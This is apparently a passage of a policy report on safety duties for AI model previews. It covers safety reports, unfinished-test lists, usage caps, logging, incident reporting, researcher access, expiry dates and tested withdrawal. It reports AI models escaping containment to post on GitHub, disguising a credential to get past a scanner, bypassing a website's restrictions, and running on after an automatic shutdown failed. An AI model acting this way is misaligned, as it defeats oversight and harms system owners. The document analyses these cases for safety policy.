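In May 2026, Kevin Hassett raised the idea of a mandatory federal review and compared it with drug approval, saying "Just like an FDA drug" (The Daily Signal, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). Under a clause in the June executive order, nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance (Just Security, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026).

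Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that compulsory vetting would probably add little security while damaging innovation and competition. The difficulties with testing give some support to the claim about security, since a regulator could spend months examining a model and still be wrong about how it would behave in use. But tests can still be useful. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos Preview could break into major operating systems, and a regulator would have wanted to know that before the public got access.

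Hassett's comparison also overlooks accelerated approval. Even an FDA for AI would probably need rules for provisional releases.

Londoño (2026) makes a more useful criticism in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño calls approval before release deeply flawed for a technology that changes so fast, and expects officials to use it against companies they dislike. But Londoño thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds under rules set by Congress. In June, nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

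The same criticism applies to a power to withdraw models, even for people who reject approval before release. Officials can use that power unusually fast on hosted models, which is valuable in an emergency and dangerous if they misuse it. Even the FDA's faster withdrawal procedure took seven months for Pepaxto. A government that stops a model the same evening can't offer the company notice and an appeal first, but it could publish its reasons within days and hear an appeal soon afterwards.

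## Disclosure and monitoring duties for an AI preview

Most disagreement about safety duties for AI previews is about how much a developer should have to do before outsiders use the model and how much it can leave until later. Publishing a safety report costs little compared with training a model, so there is a good case for requiring one on the first day of the preview. Monitoring costs more and intrudes on users' privacy, so it makes sense to require more of it as a preview spreads or becomes more dangerous. A developer also can't rely on its process for withdrawing the model until it has tested that process.

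### Four positions on when duties should begin

The strictest position is that a developer should meet every duty as soon as anyone outside the company can use the model. The British parliamentarians who criticized Google in 2025 came close to this when they asked it to treat public access as deployment and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors, which would include restricted previews. The best argument for this position is that a fault harms early users as badly as later ones. Developers would also find the duties hard to avoid, because whether outsiders are using a model is harder to dispute than whether it is finished. The drawback is that a preview for 20 testers would carry the same duties as one for 20 million people,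 so developers would have less reason to start small.

Duties could instead grow with exposure and capability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to establish agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as models improve. The company's own safety policy is similar. *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. This approach puts the most effort where the most harm is likely. But someone, usually the developer, has to measure a model's abilities before anyone knows which duties apply. Exposure is easier to measure, but it can grow quickly, as it did when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users four days after launch. A developer would have to meet the duties for a larger audience before giving that audience access.

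A more permissive view is that less evidence is acceptable before release if there is more monitoring afterwards. Accelerated approval of drugs follows this logic, and so did Google's plan to collect feedback on Gemini 2.5 Pro first and publish the safety report at the production launch. The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model that can work alone for long periods. OpenAI gave access to a limited number of its own staff and found failures that its tests had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service. It spent an hour finding a hole in the software that contained it, then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub.

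OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss, but much weaker evidence for testing less, since OpenAI still calls tests before deployment essential and no outsider was using the model. A developer allowed to release a model early in exchange for a promise to monitor it may also neglect that promise, as many drug and pesticide suppliers did.

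Finally, developers could continue to decide what to disclose and settle the rest by contract. Few people defend this as a complete system, but Lyons's argument that compulsory vetting would damage innovation lends it some support. Its main attraction is that companies can change their practices faster than legislatures can change the law. Google was publishing model cards on launch day by December 2025, before California required them. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary disclosure scheme, that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before launch. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues warn that governments that act too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, though waiting may expose society to serious harm.

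However, contract terms cannot protect people who never agreed to them, and the record of voluntary promises is discouraging. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These standards are somewhat harsh for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of these companies could have promised much more by copying existing practices. Some had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

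### Small developers and open weights

| Position | A small developer | A developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties from first outside access | Owes the same tests and reports as a large company | Must finish everything before publication |
| Duties scaled to exposure and capability | Owes little unless its model is dangerous or popular | Owes nearly full duties if the model is capable |
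| Less evidence, more monitoring | Can start cheaply but needs staff to monitor the model | Cannot use this option |
| Voluntary disclosure and contracts | Has almost no fixed costs | Can set license terms but hardly enforce them |

Full duties would be hardest on small developers. A company with ten employees may have nobody who can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If it builds on a model that a larger company has already tested, it could reasonably test and report only on what it changed. California eases the burden by asking smaller developers for only a basic report. Size is a poor guide to danger, though, because a small company's model can be as capable as a large one's. If duties depended on capability, a small company with a dangerous model would have nearly the same duties as Google.

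A developer that publishes a preview model's weights loses control of the copies, so it can't use closer monitoring to make up for having less evidence of safety at release. It also can't count the users, so the model's capability is the only practical basis for scaling the developer's duties.

Open weights let outside researchers study a model in more depth than most companies allow, and let people run it without sending their conversations to the developer. Most of these benefits would remain after a short delay. A developer could host the preview itself for a few months, finish its tests while it can still withdraw the model, and then publish the weights.

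### An invented example: one harm per million sessions

Suppose a preview causes serious harm once in every million sessions, on average. This example is invented, and real rates are rarely known. As with the rare fault discussed at the start, the developer would need about three million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. The table compares a small preview with a large one.

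| | 200,000 sessions a day | 10 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a 95% chance of seeing the harm | 15 days | About 7 hours |
| Expected harms by then | 3 | 3 |
| Expected harms in 22 days | About 4 | About 220 |
| Expected harms if the developer takes a week to respond | 1 or 2 more | 70 more |

The best argument for wide release is that the large preview produces the evidence 50 times faster with no more harm. But this advantage lasts only if the developer acts within hours. If investigating and fixing the fault takes a week, 70 more people suffer the harm in the large preview, compared with one or two in the small one.

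At the larger scale, about 220 harms would occur before a safety report published 22 days after launch, as Google's was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The delay would not necessarily have caused them, because a report on the first day could have prevented some only if the developer already knew about the fault, described it, and persuaded users to behave differently.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that harms occur independently, and that both previews attract the same kind of use. Above all, it assumes, very optimistically, that someone recognizes each harm when it occurs and tells the developer. If the developer learns of only one harm in 100, it needs about 300 million sessions for the same 95% chance. The large preview reaches that number in 30 days and the small one in more than four years, and about 300 people suffer the harm in either case. A developer that wants to learn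 from a small preview therefore has to look for harms instead of waiting for complaints.

### A safety report on the first day

The developer chooses the release date, so it can always have a report ready by then. If testing runs late, it can postpone the release or start with fewer users. The first users need the report most, because nobody outside the company has much experience with the model yet. California already requires large developers to publish a report by the time of release, but Ziosi and colleagues find that the use of model cards and system cards is uneven.

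The best objection to a deadline is that it encourages thin reports. A developer in a hurry could run fewer tests and so have fewer results to report, and Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little a report can contain. A rule could address this by listing the main dangers every report must cover, even if the entry for one is "not yet tested". The developer could then add results as they arrive.

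Developers can leave out findings that would help attackers, such as details of an unpatched software flaw. They can publish a hash of those findings instead, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, so that they can later prove what they withheld. The need to protect these details doesn't justify withholding the rest of the report.

In a restricted preview, the users should get the report on the first day. The public version could wait while those users are only testing the model. Once they start using it on systems that other people depend on, the public has the same interest in the report as it would in an open preview.

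### A dated list of unfinished tests

A safety report describes the tests that the developer has done. A list of unfinished tests would tell users what it hasn't done yet, when it expects to finish, and what will happen if a result is late or bad. Two invented entries show what this could look like:

| Unfinished test | Due | If the result is late or bad |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model helps a beginner carry out a cyberattack | January 20 | No new users until the developer has fixed the problem |
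| Whether people become emotionally dependent on it over eight weeks | March 31 | A limit on daily use |

Without such a list, outsiders can't tell an overdue test from one the developer never planned. In April 2025, Google said only that its report on dangerous capabilities would come soon. The last column matters most, because Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.

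The list should be easy for developers to write, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes timelines for evaluations among the features that company policies share. Research is unpredictable, and a company afraid of missing its dates may set them far in the future, but users can see a distant date and decide whether to wait. The list could also tell criminals which dangers a developer hasn't examined, but that risk seems minor when anyone with access can try the model.

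The duty should continue after the preview ends. A developer that retires the model before a test is due should still publish any results it has and say which tests it abandoned. The model's former users may want to know, and its successor may have the same faults.

### Notice to users and businesses

People can adjust how they use a model if they know its particular weaknesses, so a notice that a preview sometimes invents drug doses is far more useful than one that calls it experimental. Most people ignore warnings, especially ones they see every day, which is a good reason to keep notices short and show them when they matter, such as when someone asks about a dose. It is also a reason not to rely on notices for dangers that careful users can't avoid.

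Businesses that build on a preview need more information, because their own customers may not know which model they are using. For example, a company that uses a preview to answer calls about overdue bills needs to know the model's faults, which tests are unfinished, the earliest date the developer might withdraw the model, and whom to contact when something goes wrong. The company should also have to pass on the warnings that affect its customers, because a customer who gets a false answer about a debt won't have seen the developer's notices.

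Large business customers can have their lawyers ask for this information, but a small shop using the same model has no bargaining power and would get only the standard terms. Once the developer has written the notice for one business, giving it to the others takes almost no extra work.

### Notice of changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. If the developer updates a preview every two weeks, the original safety report may soon describe a version that is no longer in use. Businesses also need to know about updates because a change that improves the model overall can break a product that relies on it.

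California requires a new report only for a substantially modified model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to check at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. These revisions matter more for a preview like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic replaced after about two months, because a six-month review would do little for such a short release.

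The main problem with notices is that users will stop reading them if a developer announces every small adjustment. Some changes also need to happen immediately, and a notice that explains exactly how a safeguard failed could help people attack models that still use it.

A sensible rule would require the developer to give every version its own name and keep a public log with one line per change. The developer would run the same safety tests on each new version and notify users directly only if the results got noticeably worse. It could make an urgent safety fix first and explain it a few days later.

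### Limits on use

Limiting use gives the developer time to respond to problems before they harm many people. OpenAI says it could find the problems with its long-running model and pause access because the model's use was limited and monitored.

However, the same case shows that limiting the number of users may not contain an AI agent, a model that acts on other computer systems. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub post, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited it, including one by a rival company's model. The post was harmless, but a dangerous one would have spread the same way. Developers should also limit what an agent can access and how long it can run unattended.

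A cap on users also limits exposure imprecisely, because one business customer can start more sessions in an hour than a thousand individuals do in a month. A cap on daily sessions would be more precise. The invented example suggests basing that cap on how quickly the developer can respond. If harm occurs once per million sessions, a response takes a week, and the developer will tolerate no more than two further harms in that time, the cap should be about 290,000 sessions a day.

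The strongest argument against caps on the number of users is that the first users are often unusual. Security experts and keen programmers will not find the faults that affect lonely teenagers or people with little education. Caps also give an advantage to whoever gets in first. The developer could reduce both problems by choosing some users at random from a waiting list. It could then raise the cap in steps, reviewing what it has learned before each increase.

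### Logging and its cost to privacy

A developer can't investigate a harm without a record of what the model did. Records of single actions may not be enough, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something harmful. When a scanner stopped OpenAI's long-running model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later to get it past the scanner. Records from several accounts can also show patterns that don't appear in one account. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look across accounts for people who misuse its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

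Monitoring poses serious risks to privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and businesses paste in confidential documents. Thieves can steal these records, courts can demand them, and the developer may be tempted to use them for other purposes. People may also stop asking about sensitive subjects, including those they most need help with, if they know that someone may read their conversations.

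Developers can collect less data by reading only a random sample of sessions. Suppose a developer reads 1% of its 200,000 daily sessions. Within a day and a half, it would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per thousand sessions. Reaching the same chance for a harm that occurs once per million sessions would take more than four years. Sampling is therefore enough for common faults, but rare and severe ones call for software that checks every session.

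A reasonable compromise is to have software check every session and people read only those it flags, plus a small sample of the rest. The developer would delete other records after a fixed period, such as the 30 days Anthropic chose for its most capable models. Some harms take longer than that to appear, so users should be able to ask the developer to keep a session they think went wrong.

Heavy logging is easier to justify for a preview than for a finished model, because people who object can use something else. This holds only if the developer tells them about the logging before they start and still offers a good model with less of it.

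### Incident reports

Others may learn of a fault from a near miss in one company's preview, and they may get no other warning. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics website in June 2026. The Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but earlier notice would have let the website's owners check for themselves sooner.

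OpenAI's current policy is to investigate every failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞. Letting any employee propose an incident is a good idea because a manager can't hide one by keeping quiet. But the company still makes the final decision, and an outside rule is most useful for embarrassing incidents.

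One argument against a broad reporting duty is that it could overwhelm regulators. If a minor safeguard failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a preview with 10 million sessions a day would produce 100 reports a day. Regulators could avoid this by asking for individual reports only of serious failures and weekly counts of the others.

Strict reporting rules can punish developers for monitoring well, because a company that monitors carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't and will look worse in public. The law should therefore impose its largest fines for hiding an incident, and smaller ones or none for a near miss that the developer reports promptly. Regulators should also publish how much monitoring each company does alongside its number of incidents. If a model breaks into a system, the developer should tell the system's owner immediately, without waiting for the regulator's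 deadline.

### Access for outside researchers

OpenAI already uses OpenAI's three forms of external testing: independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and trials by specialists in their own fields. But a developer that chooses its testers can also decide how much they see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

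- With "black-box" access, researchers can send requests to the model and read its answers. This may be enough for a minor update.
- With "grey-box" access, they also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. This suits a large jump in capability.
- With "white-box" access, they can examine the whole model and retrain it. This suits a step change, or a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

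More access helps researchers find dangers the developer missed and avoid overstating dangers. It also gives the public more reason to trust the results. But researchers could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and the developer's staff have to spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which files.

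Time is often the biggest constraint on outside evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some evaluations take more than 20 business days, which can delay a release. A preview gives researchers a month or two to work while a limited number of people use the model. They would still need some access before the preview, since tests that begin on its first day can't prevent harms that day.

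The developer should also keep the tested version available to researchers after it updates the preview, so that others can check the findings. It should let researchers publish once it has had a short time to fix the problems they found. Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets, but researchers can do little to protect the public if those agreements stop them from warning it about dangerous faults.

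### An expiry date

Gemini 3.1 Pro has been in preview for more than nine months. An expiry date would make Google either finish the work it associates with general availability or explain why it needs more time. As in Japan's scheme for cell therapies, the deadline would take effect even if no regulator was paying attention.

Six months seems long enough for a preview because AI models change so fast, though the developer should be able to extend it once if it publishes its reasons. The EU sets a similar limit for real-world tests of high-risk AI systems. The developer should stop accepting new users on the expiry date. Unless the preview is dangerous, existing users should get a few more weeks to move to another model.

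The best objection to a deadline for previews is that it could make a developer declare a model finished too early. This would be worse than a long preview, because users would also lose the warning. An expiry date therefore needs to come with published criteria for general availability. A developer could also replace each preview with a new one every five months and never finish its tests. To prevent this, unfinished tests should carry over to the next model with their original dates, unless the developer can show that they no longer apply.

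### Criteria for general availability

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision shows that a company can apply a safety standard even when it costs money. But outsiders can learn little from it unless they know what the standard was and how far short the model fell.

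If the developer publishes its criteria when the preview opens, it can't easily lower them later to suit the results. The criteria could include finishing every test on the list, fixing all known serious faults, and keeping harmful failures below a stated rate for a month. Current policies give little of this detail. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because companies often use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

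Developers can reasonably reply that they don't know in advance which faults will matter. A preview may reveal a danger that none of the criteria cover, and a developer that has met its published criteria will be under pressure to release the model anyway. The criteria should therefore be a minimum. The developer could add to them at any time, but should have to explain publicly if it removes or weakens one.

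Some companies may prefer a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and says it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Until developers can make them that rigorous, outsiders can more easily check a short list of measurable conditions.

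### A tested means of withdrawal

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to stay offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

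OpenAI describes its improved arrangements in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, and in OpenAI's *Control Room*, on the central system that stops its research jobs. It works in these steps:

1. A monitoring system or a member of staff decides that a job should stop.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission.
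4. They refuse the request, so the model produces nothing more.

The whole process takes at most 35 seconds. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The stop doesn't depend on the researcher's own program, which might lack a working off switch. If Control Room breaks down, the model's output stops too.

The 35-second limit applies to research, not to public models. OpenAI has separate means of taking those offline, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A public preview needs its own limit, though perhaps not one measured in seconds. In the invented example with 10 million sessions a day, a delay of two and a half hours would cause about one more harm, while a week of indecision would cause 70. For ordinary conversations, the developer gains most by deciding quickly. Seconds matter much more when an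 agent is attacking another company's computers, and stopping its output does not undo what it has already done.

Withdrawing a preview can cause harm too. If a clinic uses the preview to sort urgent messages, a sudden stop could delay someone's treatment. A system that shuts everything down when it fails could turn a minor fault into a long outage. These risks are good reasons to offer milder steps, such as blocking one type of request, switching off an agent's internet access, or returning to an older model, and to tell businesses from the start that they need a substitute.

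The developer should therefore test withdrawing the preview before it opens and regularly afterwards. It could switch a small share of users to an older model without warning, measure how long the switch takes, and check that those users can't still reach the preview another way. Some businesses would dislike these drills, but they would learn whether their own substitutes for the preview work.

Someone must also have the authority to order a withdrawal. *Deployment corrections* (2023) was an early proposal for contingency plans in case a developer's pre-release checks fall short. Such a plan should name the person who can stop the model and a deputy, so that an urgent decision doesn't have to wait for a meeting. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law would also need to give government experts the legal authority to respond to a catastrophic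 risk. That authority would help if a company refused to act, provided that officials had to give their reasons and the company could appeal. In most cases, though, the developer will know about the danger first and be able to stop the model sooner than any government could.
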